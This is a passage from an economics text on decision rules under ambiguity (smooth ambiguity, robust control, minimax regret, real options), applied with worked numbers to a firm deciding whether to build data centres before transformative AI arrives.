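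The firm may also want part of a project that it would refuse as a whole. At a = 0.01, the full project is worth −3.0 billion to the stand-alone firm, but a third of it is worth about +1.0 billion. A maxmin firm with the same range of probabilities would refuse even 1% of the project, since its worst case is a loss at any size. Klibanoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of φ. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short stretch, so the firm behaves almost like an expected-utility firm when the stakes are small. Maxmin has a kink because the worst-case probability jumps from one end of the range to the other when a small bet on early arrival becomes a small bet against it.

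### Separating beliefs from attitudes

In the smooth formula, the weights describe the firm's beliefs and φ describes its attitude toward not knowing more. Klibanoff and colleagues present this separation as the main advantage over maxmin, in which a single set of probabilities represents both. If one company acts on a range from 0.05 to 0.40 and another on a range from 0.15 to 0.30, an economist using maxmin can't tell whether the first company has read more conflicting forecasts or is more timid. In the smooth model, a new forecast changes the weights but not φ.

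Klibanoff and colleagues also object that maxmin and alpha-maxmin depend only on the ends of the range. A board that has heard 0.40 from nine advisers and 0.05 from one has the same range as a board that has heard the reverse, so both rules treat the two boards alike, but the smooth rule does not. If a stand-alone firm hears 0.30 from nine advisers and 0.05 from a tenth, and trusts them all equally, it builds as long as a is below about 0.054, roughly eight times the level at which the half-and-half firm stops building.

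Even a firm that can put weights on the probabilities may have reason not to average them as a follower of Savage would. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who consults several experts and thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular one is the best informed. That 20% is based on much less information than the 20% chance of winning a lottery with published odds, so the manager may want to be more careful with it. In their axioms, the decision maker follows expected utility both when betting on lotteries and when betting on which probability is right, but may be more risk-averse about the second kind of bet. The curvature of φ measures this extra risk aversion.

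The reply explains why someone might not average, but it doesn't help a firm that doubts its weights as much as it would doubt a single probability. The weights are also hard to interpret for an event that happens at most once. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth formula from different axioms and study the special case in which the decision maker believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. That belief is reasonable for an urn, since enough draws with replacement would show the mix of colours. But if transformative AI arrives in 2029, nobody will learn whether the adviser who said 0.05 or the one who said 0.40 had the right probability. Klibanoff and colleagues suggest tying each probability to a checkable fact. A firm might think that early arrival has a probability of 0.40 if current training methods keep improving models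 at the present rate through 2028, and 0.05 if they stall. Its weights would then be beliefs about whether that improvement continues, and it could bet on the outcome.

### One reference probability and a penalty for distance

Robust control comes from engineering, where designers want a controller that still works if their model of the machine is slightly wrong. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted it to economic decisions, and in 2001 they proposed the rule now called multiplier preferences. As Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, explains it, the decision maker has a best guess, q, but does not fully trust it. Other probabilities are plausible too, but less so the further they are from q. In the two-state example,

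value of a plan = the minimum, over all p from 0 to 1, of [expected value at p + θ × R(p, q)],

where R(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

R is the relative entropy of p with respect to q, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when p equals q and rises slowly at first. Moving from 0.225 to 0.20 gives a relative entropy of 0.0018, while moving to 0.05 gives 0.118, about 64 times as much. The parameter θ sets the penalty for that distance. The rule can be pictured as a game in which an imaginary opponent picks p to hurt the firm, but the firm's payoff rises by θ × R(p, q). A high θ keeps the opponent close to q, so the firm in effect trusts its best guess, while a low θ lets the opponent choose a p far from q.

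To find the probability the opponent picks against building, take the derivative with respect to p and set it to zero. Building pays 250 more on early arrival than on late arrival, so

250 + θ[ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))] = 0,

and therefore

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp(−250/θ).

If a plan gains from early arrival, the tilted probability shrinks the odds of early arrival by a factor that depends on θ and the size of the gain. If a plan does better on late arrival, the odds of early arrival grow instead. For example, waiting pays the exposed firm 150 less on early arrival than on late arrival, so the odds of early arrival grow by a factor of exp(150/θ). Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, compare the tilt to Murphy's law because outcomes become more likely the less the decision maker wants them.

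Substituting the tilted probability back into the formula gives the value of the plan:

−θ ln[q exp(−u(early)/θ) + (1 − q) exp(−u(late)/θ)].

Suppose the stand-alone firm's reference probability is 0.225 and θ is measured in billions of dollars. At θ = 1000, building is worth +$1.05 billion, so the firm builds. At θ = 200, the firm tilts the probability down to about 0.08 and building is worth −$15.0 billion, so it waits. The firm switches from waiting to building when θ rises above about 820.

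The firm may build even when the tilted probability is below the stand-alone firm's threshold of 0.20. At θ = 1000 the tilted probability is 0.184, which gives building an expected value of −3.9 billion, but the penalty adds back 4.95 billion because the firm treats 0.184 as less plausible than 0.225. The firm therefore builds. The tilted probability shows how the firm would value a small addition to a plan it had already adopted. Having built the whole project, this firm would not want any more of it, and if it could choose the size, it would build only about 60%.

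An exposed firm with a reference probability of 0.10 switches from waiting to building as θ falls. At θ = 200, building is worth −35.2 billion and waiting −21.2 billion, so the firm waits. At θ = 50, the values are −44.8 billion and −53.4 billion, so it builds. The switch occurs at about θ = 62, where the firm values building as though the chance of early arrival were about 0.2%, and waiting as though it were about 55%. At θ = 50, those probabilities are less than 0.1% and 69%. A firm whose best guess is 10% must therefore fear error very strongly before that fear leads it to build.

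Research on investors shows the same dependence on what the decision maker stands to lose. *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings* (Xepapadeas and Vardas, 2004) finds that a robust investor may hold more risky assets in total than a standard risk-averse investor. With two risky assets, the robust investor buys more of one and less of the other. In *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing* (Balter, Maenhout and Xing, 2023), investors worry most about the error that would hurt their own strategy. Those who want to hedge over time fear that returns persist, while risk-tolerant investors who want to speculate fear that returns reverse.

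### Doubting the weights or doubting the model

The formulas for smooth ambiguity and robust control are closely related. Hansen and Sargent distinguish a decision maker that accepts a list of models and doubts only the weights it has put on them from one that doubts every model on the list. In the first case, if relative entropy measures how far off the weights could be, the result is the smooth formula with the exponential φ, and a equals 1/θ.

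We can therefore compare both kinds of doubt on one scale. The stand-alone firm has an average probability of 0.225 in both examples. When it doubts only its equal weights on 0.05 and 0.40, it stops building once θ falls to about 151 (1/0.0066). When it doubts the probability itself, it stops at about 820. A firm with θ = 400 would therefore build in the first case and wait in the second. The imaginary opponent is more constrained in the first case, because changing the weights can only move the average probability between 0.05 and 0.40, and incurs a larger penalty for doing so.

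The theories also approach different versions of maxmin. As a grows, the smooth firm approaches judging each plan at 0.05 or 0.40, whichever is worse for that plan. As θ falls to zero, the multiplier firm's penalty vanishes and it considers every probability from 0 to 1. Each plan is then worth its worst outcome, which is −50 billion for building and −150 billion for the exposed firm's waiting. In this example the firms make the same decisions in both limits, but the multiplier version is more extreme because it ignores the advisers' range. Robust control can also reproduce maxmin exactly. Strzalecki describes a broader family of rules in which the penalty can take almost any form. If the penalty is zero for probabilities inside a chosen set and infinite outside it, the rule is Gilboa and Schmeidler's. Hansen and Sargent's own variant uses the set of all probabilities within a fixed relative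 entropy of q.

### Which errors should a firm fear?

With no limit on θ, robust control could justify almost any caution. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk, and Model Detection* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) proposes limiting the fear to models that the available data could not easily rule out, as measured by the detection error probability. A statistician initially treats the reference model and the worst-case model as equally likely, then picks whichever better fits all the data. The detection error probability is the chance of picking the wrong model, averaged over the case where the reference model is true and the case where the worst-case model is true. It is one half when the data cannot distinguish the two models and falls towards zero as data accumulate. If it is very low, the firm should already have rejected the worst-case model,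 and θ is too small.

Suppose a reference model is wrong about the average quarterly growth of some series by a fraction of the size of a typical quarterly shock. Anderson and colleagues calculate how often a statistician with 200 quarters of data would pick the wrong model. If the fraction is 0.1, this happens 24% of the time, so fearing such an error is reasonable. At 0.2 the figure is about 8%, and at 0.4 it is 0.2%, which makes the fear hard to defend. They also explain that the decision maker doesn't wait and learn because telling the models apart would take so long that someone who discounts the future may as well treat the doubt as permanent.

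If the firm's only evidence is the record of past arrivals of transformative AI, which is empty, the detection error probability is one half for any pair of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so no θ is too small. Seeing whether AI arrives by 2030 would hardly help. The stand-alone firm's reference probability is 0.225, and its tilted probability at θ = 200 is 0.077. A statistician who saw the 2030 outcome would still choose wrongly between them about 43% of the time.

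A modest number of comparable cases would make these probabilities much easier to tell apart. With twenty independent cases, each having the same chance of success, the error in telling 0.225 from 0.077 would fall to about 17%. With only five cases, the error would fall to 6% in telling 0.10 from 0.69, the probability that the exposed firm uses for waiting at θ = 50. A firm that thought it had even a handful of relevant precedents, such as earlier forecasts of general-purpose technologies, could not reasonably be as fearful as this exposed firm must be to build. But it would have to decide which precedents are relevant, and the test provides no way to do that.

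A company could apply the test to something it does observe, such as quarterly revenue from AI services, but the record is still short. With 16 quarters of data instead of 200, the statistician's error for a shift of 0.2 rises from 8% to about 34%. The shift would have to be about 0.7 of a typical quarterly shock to bring the error back to 8%. A company could therefore reasonably fear much larger errors in its revenue model than a forecaster with fifty years of data could. It would also need a second model to link revenue to the arrival of transformative AI, and revenue data can't test that model until it is too late to matter for the decision.

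Detection error probabilities do not set a useful lower limit on θ for AI timelines. This weakens robust control as an explanation of buildouts, because an economist can pick whatever θ fits the spending. The lack of a useful limit may also accurately reflect the problem, since the evidence allows very different views.

### The same choices as a more risk-averse firm

Under multiplier preferences, the ranking of plans depends only on the average of exp(−u/θ), taken at the reference probability q. A stand-alone firm with q = 0.225 and θ = 200 therefore makes the same choices about building as an expected-utility firm that is sure the probability is 0.225 and has the utility function −exp(−x/200), where x is in billions of dollars. No set of choices about AI projects alone could show whether a firm doubts its model, like the first, or dislikes wide swings in profit, like the second.

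Strzalecki shows that the rule matches expected utility with a more sharply curved utility function only when distance is measured by relative entropy. The equivalence is therefore not a general result about fearing a wrong model. Later work, such as Maenhout, Vedolin and Xing's *Generalized Robustness and Dynamic Pessimism*, replaces relative entropy with a wider family of measures.

Financial economists have long faced the same problem of interpretation. Shares have earned much more than safe assets, and plausible levels of risk aversion explain only a small part of this gap, called the equity premium. In *Robust Portfolio Rules and Asset Pricing*, Maenhout (2004) finds that fear of a wrong model can produce a premium of 4% to 6% with reasonable parameters. The same returns could also come from investors who trust their model but are extremely risk-averse.

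An observer who only wants to know q can partly ignore whether the firm fears a wrong model or is risk-averse. At θ = 200, the stand-alone firm and the equivalent risk-averse firm both build only if q is at least 0.31. The exposed firm's threshold is 0.14 at θ = 200 but 0.079 at θ = 50, compared with 0.125 for an expected-utility firm that counts only dollars. In either case, the observer needs to know θ before inferring anything from the decision to build. But q is a settled belief for the risk-averse firm and an untrusted best guess for the firm that fears a wrong model.

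Strzalecki separates the two using bets with known odds. Suppose both firms are offered a draw from a drum in which 9 of the 40 tickets win $200 billion and the rest lose $50 billion. The chance of winning is 0.225, the same as the reference probability of early arrival. The multiplier firm has no model to doubt, so it values the draw at its average of $6.25 billion and accepts. The risk-averse firm values it at −$15.0 billion, just as it values the AI project, and refuses. In an experiment, a researcher can measure a person's risk aversion from the sure amount they would take in place of a bet on Ellsberg's known urn, and then calculate θ from the corresponding amount for the unknown urn.

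Nobody can run this experiment on a technology company, but how the company treats familiar hazards such as fires and hardware failures might serve as a rough substitute. An analyst who skips this step can overestimate or underestimate risk aversion. Klibanoff and colleagues consider an investor dividing one dollar between a safe asset and an ambiguous one. With risk aversion fixed, the safe share rises from 13 to 68 cents as ambiguity aversion goes from zero to the highest level they try. An analyst who ignored ambiguity would conclude that the investor was very averse to risk. When the alternative to the ambiguous asset is a risky one with known odds, the ambiguity-averse investor increases their holding of the risky asset from 48 to 64 cents, and so looks less risk-averse than they are.

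Robust and risk-averse firms should also behave differently across lines of business. Anderson and colleagues point out that risk aversion is a fixed taste, so it should be the same in every setting, while the right θ depends on how easily the firm could detect an error in its model from the data in each setting. A robust firm should therefore look nearly indifferent to risk in a business with a long record of demand, such as data storage, and very averse to it when deciding whether to build for transformative AI. A firm that is only risk-averse should be equally cautious about both if the possible gains, losses and odds are the same.

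## Minimax regret and planning for many scenarios

Under maxmin, waiting is worth zero to the stand-alone firm, even though the firm misses a gain of $200 billion if it waits and AI arrives early. A firm that follows minimax regret counts that missed gain as a cost. Its regret in each scenario is how far its plan falls short of the best plan for that scenario, and it chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret.

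### Regret with and without probabilities

Savage proposed the rule in 1951, three years before he published his axioms for expected utility. In his version, the firm subtracts a plan's payoff in each state from the highest payoff any plan would give in that state.

| Plan | Regret on early arrival | Regret on late arrival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build (either firm) | 0 | 50 | 50 |
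| Wait (stand-alone firm) | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Wait (exposed firm) | 350 | 0 | 350 |

Both firms build, by much the same reasoning that some AI executives use when they compare overbuilding with underbuilding. But Savage's version doesn't use probabilities, so both firms would build even if every forecaster put the chance of early arrival at one in a million.

A second version uses the set of credible probabilities. A plan's regret at each probability is the expected value of the best plan at that probability minus the plan's own expected value. With a range from 0.05 to 0.40, the stand-alone firm's largest regret is $37.5 billion from building, at 0.05, and $50 billion from waiting, at 0.40. It therefore builds, as does the exposed firm, whose largest regrets are $30 billion from building and $110 billion from waiting.

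When there are only two plans, this version reduces to a simple rule. Let a and b be the lowest and highest credible probabilities, and let t be the threshold probability, L/(L + G). At probability p, building is ahead of waiting by (L + G)(p − t). If t lies between a and b, then

largest regret from building = (L + G)(t − a),

largest regret from waiting = (L + G)(b − t).

The firm builds if t − a is no more than b − t, which means that

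(a + b)/2 ≥ t.

In words, it builds when the midpoint of its range is at least the threshold t. If t lies outside the range, one plan is best at every credible probability, and the midpoint rule picks that plan. In *Robust Forecasting*, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2020) derive the same rule for a forecaster who must say yes or no without knowing which of several distributions is right. The losses from a false yes and a missed yes replace L and G.

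The midpoint here is 0.225, which is above both firms' thresholds but only just above the stand-alone firm's. If the top of the range fell from 0.40 to 0.34, the stand-alone firm would wait. With two plans, the firm always makes the same choice as an expected-utility firm that is sure of the midpoint. An observer who sees the firm build can therefore infer that the midpoint is at least t, but not whether the firm has a range or a single estimate.

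Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, brings probabilities in another way, by modeling people who anticipate how they will feel once they know the outcome. A firm that decides this way starts from Savage's regrets for each state and averages them at each credible probability. For the stand-alone firm, the largest expected regret is 50 × 0.95, or $47.5 billion, if it builds and 200 × 0.40, or $80 billion, if it waits. The firm builds if 0.2a + 0.8b is at least 0.2, so the top of its range counts four times as much as the bottom. With a range from 0.05 to 0.25, it would build, although the midpoint rule would have it wait. In what follows, regret with a set of probabilities means the midpoint version.

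### Why maxmin gives a different answer

The economist Charles Manski has long argued for minimax regret in public policy. Manski (2025) explains in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that maxmin depends on the worst absolute outcome, while minimax regret depends on the worst outcome relative to the best achievable. The two rules agree only in special cases, mainly when the best achievable outcome is the same in every state. For the stand-alone firm, the best achievable expected value is zero at a probability of 0.05 and $50 billion at 0.40. Under maxmin, the missed $50 billion does not affect the decision, and the firm waits.

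Manski's main argument for the rule is that a plan with a small maximum regret is close to the best choice whatever the truth turns out to be. This argument supports a plan only if its maximum regret is small. Building could leave the stand-alone firm $37.5 billion short of the best choice, and the rule favors building only because waiting could leave the firm even further short.

If a firm suffers the same loss in some state whatever it does, that loss has no effect on regret, because it lowers every plan's payoff in that state equally. Suppose early arrival would destroy $150 billion of the stand-alone firm's existing business whether or not it builds. Building then pays $50 billion if arrival is early and −$50 billion otherwise, while waiting pays −$150 billion or 0. The regrets are the same as before. But the maxmin value is now −$45 billion for building and −$60 billion for waiting,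 so a maxmin firm switches from waiting to building, which now hedges against early arrival.

Regret depends only on differences between plans, so costs common to all plans don't affect it. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, count this as an advantage because planners often can't estimate those costs. For instance, someone using the rule to decide how many power stations Britain needs doesn't have to know the cost of converting homes to hydrogen heating. Britain's grid operator has used minimax regret in its annual review of which network projects to start. For an AI company, the rule also removes the conflict between judging the project and judging the whole firm, for the same reason.

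In a simulation, Anderson and Zachary drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three plans in two equally likely scenarios. Choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret gave an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for choosing the plan with the smallest maximum cost. Minimising expected cost, which requires knowing that the scenarios are equally likely, gave the best possible average of 0.325. Minimax regret came close to that in this setting, though real scenarios are seldom equally likely.

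### A third option that nobody chooses

The usual objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the firm's choice even if the firm rejects the new option. Suppose an engineer proposes that the stand-alone firm do a half-size buildout designed around today's customers. It would earn $20 billion if arrival is late, but lose $40 billion if arrival is early, because its equipment would be obsolete.

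| Plan | Value at p = 0.05 | Value at p = 0.40 | Largest regret without the half-size plan | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | −37.5 | +50 | 37.5 | 54.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Half-size | +17 | −4 | – | 54 |

The firm would have built before the proposal, but now it waits. The half-size plan is the best choice at a probability of 0.05, so it raises the regret from building at that probability by 17, even though the firm doesn't choose it. Waiting is also odd because no expected-utility firm would choose it, whatever probability it held. The half-size plan is better than waiting at any probability below one third, and building is better than waiting at any probability above 0.20. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example, in which no set of probabilities would justify the minimax regret choice.

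The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, writing that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Maxmin meets this condition because, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains, adding or removing options never changes how it ranks the rest. Anderson and Zachary show that regret-based rules can't easily be changed to meet it. If a firm has at least three options and bases its decision on a continuous function of their regrets, it can satisfy Chernoff's condition only by minimising expected cost under some fixed probabilities.

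Manski (2008) replies in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* that Chernoff never showed that the rule leads to worse outcomes. Decision makers want to do well with the options they actually have, and need not care what they would have chosen from a different list. The argument works well for one of Manski's examples, a farmer deciding whether to plant corn, plant soy or leave the land fallow. It works less well in a company, where the people who write the list may want a particular result. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a plan is the cheapest in even one scenario, someone can invent an extra option that makes it the choice under Savage's version. A division that opposed a buildout could commission a study of an alternative it did not intend to carry out.

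This manipulation has limits. Under an axiom that Anderson and Zachary attribute to the economist Jörg Stoye, a new option can't change the choice between existing ones if, in every scenario, an existing option is at least as good as the new one. The half-size plan affects the choice only because it is the best option when early arrival is unlikely. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that an option worse than another in every state can never serve as a decoy. Anderson and Zachary also suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which makes extreme proposals less influential.

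Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, turns the objection into a test for perceived ambiguity. If adding an option that a person rejects changes their choice among the others, that suggests they perceive ambiguity. An outsider could apply this test to an AI company only if they knew which plans its board had rejected, and companies rarely publish those.

### Building part of the project

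If the firm can build any fraction of the original project, minimax regret usually leads it to build some of it. Manski's 2025 paper derives the formula for a health planner dividing patients between two treatments. In the running example, the best fraction is

x = (b − t)/(b − a),

provided that t lies within the range. The stand-alone firm builds about 57% of the project, which cuts its largest regret from $37.5 billion to $21.4 billion. If the protection for the exposed firm's business also scales with x, that firm builds about 79%. Under maxmin the fractions were zero and three eighths.

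The preference for partial commitments also means the outcome can depend on how many projects a board reviews at once. Suppose the stand-alone firm considers two identical buildouts. If the board reviews them separately, it approves both, because each has a largest regret of 37.5 if built and 50 if not. If it reviews them together, the largest regret is 100 for building neither, 75 for building both and 50 for building one, so it approves only one. Anderson and Zachary find the same pattern in an example where the costs of two projects add up, so neither project makes the other less useful.

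Minimax regret can lead a decision maker to act as though a model were fully reliable. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, consider a decision maker with a noisy estimate of a policy's effect, where the true effect may also differ from what the study measures by up to a known amount. If that amount is no more than about 1.25 times the standard error of the estimate, the decision maker should adopt the policy whenever the estimate is positive, as if the study had no such flaw. The rule prescribes partial or randomised adoption only when the possible difference is larger. An AI company with a short, noisy revenue record could therefore follow minimax regret and still appear to trust its model completely.

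### Stress-testing a plan and revising it

Planners can also look at all the ways a plan can go wrong, instead of only its largest regret. Robust decision making, a method associated with the research organisation RAND, uses computers to do this. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring.

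1. They list their goals, some candidate plans, and the facts they are unsure about.
2. They calculate how each plan performs under many combinations of those facts.
3. They look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.

Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, used the method to plan a mix of munitions and found one strategy that performed well across a wide range of futures. The revised plan is often adaptive, meaning it specifies in advance how to respond to new information. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost.

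Suppose a stand-alone firm wants to lose no more than $30 billion and to end up no more than $130 billion short of the best plan. Building everything now breaks the first limit if arrival is late, and waiting breaks the second if arrival is early. The firm therefore tries a staged plan. It secures land and power now, because these take years to arrange and keep their value better than chips do, and orders chips only when some indicator of AI progress passes a set level. In the invented figures below, land and power cost the firm $10 billion if they go unused, and its payoff is $150 billion if arrival is early and the warning comes in time to order chips.

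| Scenario | Build now | Wait | Staged plan | Revised staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival, timely warning | +200 | 0 | +150 | +170 |
| Early arrival, no warning | +200 | 0 | −10 | +74 |
| Late arrival, no false alarm | −50 | 0 | −10 | −26 |
| Late arrival, false alarm | −50 | 0 | −50 | −26 |

The first staged plan fails whenever the indicator is wrong. If AI arrives without warning, the firm ends up $210 billion short, and after a false alarm it has bought chips it didn't need. So the firm revises the plan to order 40% of the chips now and the rest only if a second, independent indicator confirms the first. The revised plan stays within both limits in all four scenarios, as long as the two indicators don't give a false alarm together. If the second indicator delays a genuine warning, the firm still makes $74 billion.

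The revised plan succeeds because the firm has limited its losses. A firm following Savage's version of minimax regret would build everything now, because its regret could then never exceed $50 billion. The example also leaves out how likely each scenario is, so it can't be used to work out how much the firm should pay for the chance to delay, which the next section addresses.

A real analysis would vary the date of arrival, ordinary demand, chip prices and construction delays over thousands of runs. The result would still depend on which runs the analysts included. A plan that fails in 5% of the runs does not necessarily have a 5% chance of failing, because the runs may not be equally likely. Minimax rules are even more sensitive to the choice of runs. Anderson and Zachary show that if a planner has only one quantity to set, such as the size of a buildout, two scenarios are enough to determine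 the answer, however many the planner has listed. An analyst who uses a minimax rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore depend on an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios.

### Advice for people who cannot agree on a timeline

RAND has since given similar advice about AI itself. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. People with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, and the disagreement may last until events settle it.

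They therefore recommend treating forecasts as a source of scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Decision makers should prioritise actions that are useful on any timeline over those that make sense only on some. They should also decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research.

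Sarma and colleagues don't want these triggers to set off automatic responses. AI systems have passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, but no single one led to a dramatic change in policy, partly because people disputed what each milestone meant. On this view, when an indicator passes its set level, the board should review the chip order instead of placing it automatically.

Most of this advice is for the US government and only partly applies to a profit-seeking firm. The actions that Sarma and colleagues consider useful on any timeline mostly involve technical expertise, ways of evaluating AI systems, and monitoring of progress. These cost little compared with a buildout, and a government benefits from them whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The value of a data centre full of chips depends on when AI arrives, at least in the running example. Land, power and skilled staff are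 the parts of a buildout that come closest to being useful on any timeline.

Sarma and colleagues also want governments to support AI research and infrastructure continuously, whatever their beliefs about timelines, because stopping and starting is expensive and may let competitors get ahead. A government can justify this spending by the country's long-term position, but a company has to earn a return and can run out of money before it does. Sarma and colleagues say little about how much a company should build. They advise AI laboratories to balance new capabilities with safety research. For investors, they put more weight on whether investment as a whole covers a range of timelines than on whether each portfolio is hedged. That weakens the case for robust planning by any one firm, since shareholders can spread their money across companies that are betting on different dates. Managers, whose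 jobs depend on a single company, have more reason to want a plan that their company can survive under any timeline.

The report also warns that people who compare the harm from being unprepared with the harm from preparing too much can justify almost any amount of precaution, because the harm from being unprepared is vivid and the opportunities lost through precaution are hard to see. The warning applies to minimax regret as well, since a company that compares a missed $200 billion with a wasted $50 billion may overlook what else it could have done with the money. If an alternative project would have earned a sure $20 billion, the stand-alone firm's threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.28, which is above the midpoint of its range, so it no longer builds.

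Sarma and colleagues call capital investment one of the more robust signals about AGI timelines. They read it as evidence that the industry believes in near-term progress, though they warn that markets can be irrational. But a company that followed their own recommendations might secure power and buy some chips purely as a precaution. If many companies plan this way, a forecaster who treats their spending as a prediction will overestimate how confident they are that AGI is coming soon.

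## When to build: irreversible investment and rivals under ambiguity

So far, the stand-alone and exposed firms have mostly made a single choice between building and waiting. A real company that waits can usually build later, when it knows more, but once it builds, it can't get most of its money back. Building early therefore gives up a chance to avoid a loss. Economists call this chance the option to delay, or the value of waiting, and it changes both the threshold for building and how ambiguity affects the decision.

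### What the chance to delay is worth

Suppose the stand-alone firm can hold off until it learns whether AI will arrive early. If so, it can still build in time to earn $150 billion, less than the $200 billion it would earn by building now. If not, it builds nothing and loses nothing. Delay is then worth 150p, and the firm builds now only if

250p − 50 ≥ 150p, or p ≥ 0.50.

The threshold was 0.20 when the firm had only one chance to build. At a probability of 0.225, waiting is worth $33.75 billion and building now is worth $6.25 billion, so the firm should pay up to $27.5 billion to keep the option of building later. An observer who overlooked that option would see the firm wait and infer that the probability was below 0.20, when it might be 0.45.

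Added risk raises the value of this opportunity, while ambiguity lowers it. Raising both gains on early arrival by $31 billion and the loss on late arrival by $9 billion adds risk without changing the average payoff of building now, which stays at $6.25 billion at a probability of 0.225. The value of delay rises to $40.7 billion because the delaying firm gets the larger gain and avoids the larger loss. If the firm instead faces the original payoffs and applies maxmin to the range from 0.05 to 0.40, the value of delay falls to $7.5 billion and that of building now falls to −$37.5 billion. Ambiguity strengthens the case for delay because it reduces the value of building now by much more.

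The exposed firm built under maxmin because waiting would have cost it $150 billion if arrival came early. It would wait too if it could recover more than about $56 billion of that by building late, so its decision depends on how much latecomers lose.

### Nishimura and Ozaki's model

In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002; journal version 2007), Nishimura and Ozaki begin with a two-period example much like this one, then let the firm invest at any date. The firm owns a patent but must sink a cost I into a factory before it can earn anything. It dislikes ambiguity but not risk.

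1. The profit the factory would earn, π, grows at an average rate μ, called the drift, with random shocks of volatility σ. The firm is unsure of the drift. It treats every rate from μ − κσ to μ + κσ as credible, so κ measures ambiguity.
2. A finished factory gains from growth, so its worst case is the lowest drift, m = μ − κσ. With a discount rate ρ, the firm values the factory at W = π/(ρ − m).
3. The unused patent gains from growth as well, so the firm values it at the same drift. While the firm waits, the patent's value must rise at the rate ρ on average, which makes it proportional to W^α, where α is the positive root of ½σ²α(α − 1) + mα − ρ = 0.
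4. At the trigger, W\*, the patent is worth exactly W\* − I, and its value is rising one for one with W, so the firm can't gain by moving a little earlier or later. These two conditions give W\* = αI/(α − 1), and the profit trigger is (ρ − m)W\*.

Nishimura and Ozaki require the candidate models to agree on which events are impossible. A standard theorem then implies that the models all have the same volatility, so they differ only in drift. Drift also remains uncertain even after decades of data. If annual volatility is 20%, an estimate of average growth from 25 years of data still has a standard error of four percentage points.

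Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion, the discount rate is 10% and the reference drift is 4%. In the last row below, κ is 0.2, so credible drifts run from 0% to 8%. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Case | Yearly profit at which the firm builds | Project value at which it builds | Value of the opportunity when profit is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility 20%, no ambiguity | 13.6 | 226 | 73 |
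| Volatility 30%, no ambiguity | 17.0 | 283 | 81 |
| Volatility 20%, κ = 0.2 | 15.6 | 156 | 16 |

Both risk and ambiguity make the firm wait for a higher profit before it invests. More risk makes the opportunity to invest more valuable, because the firm can wait for good times and skip the bad ones. Ambiguity makes the opportunity less valuable, but it reduces the value of the finished project even more. The ambiguity-averse firm values the project at $10 per dollar of current profit, while the firm sure of 4% growth values it at $16.7.

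Measured in project value, though, the trigger falls from 226 to 156. The ambiguity-averse firm is less willing to wait than the other firm because it expects less growth in the meantime. It builds later only because it values the project so much less.

The firm also makes exactly the same choices as one that is sure growth will be 0%. An observer who knew the costs and the volatility could use the date it builds to work out the lowest growth rate it takes seriously, but not its best guess of 4%.

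### When ambiguity brings building forward

Nishimura and Ozaki contrast their result with a job search, where ambiguity about wage offers makes people stop looking sooner. The difference arises because accepting a job ends the searcher's uncertainty, whereas building a factory exposes the firm to it. Miao and Wang (2011), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, show more generally that ambiguity can delay or hasten a decision, depending on whether the payoff from acting or the payoff from waiting is more ambiguous.

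In the data centre example, suppose a customer will take over the finished project at the price that 4% growth would justify, so that growth is ambiguous only until the firm builds. The firm still builds when the project is worth $156 billion, but the customer's price reaches that figure at a yearly profit of $9.3 billion. The profit trigger was $13.6 billion without ambiguity and $15.6 billion when growth was ambiguous both before and after building. As the range of possible growth rates widens without limit, the trigger falls towards $6 billion, where the project only just covers its cost and waiting has no value.

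Chevalier-Roignant, Trigeorgis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Real options under ambiguity with rare events*. Their firm also knows what the project is worth on the day it builds and is unsure only how that value will change before then. They prove that greater ambiguity aversion lowers the trigger in this case. A company that has leased out its computing capacity in advance to a reliable tenant at a fixed price is closer to this case than one that builds before finding customers.

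Trojanowska and Kort (2010), in *The Worst Case for Real Options*, found that ambiguity no longer always delays investment when the project has a finite life. If the data centre lasts L years, its value becomes π(1 − e^(−(ρ − m)L))/(ρ − m), and the triggers, in billions of dollars a year, change as follows.

| Life of the project | Trigger without ambiguity | Trigger with κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 52.4 | 39.6 |
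| 20 years | 19.4 | 18.0 |
| 40 years | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| No end | 13.6 | 15.6 |

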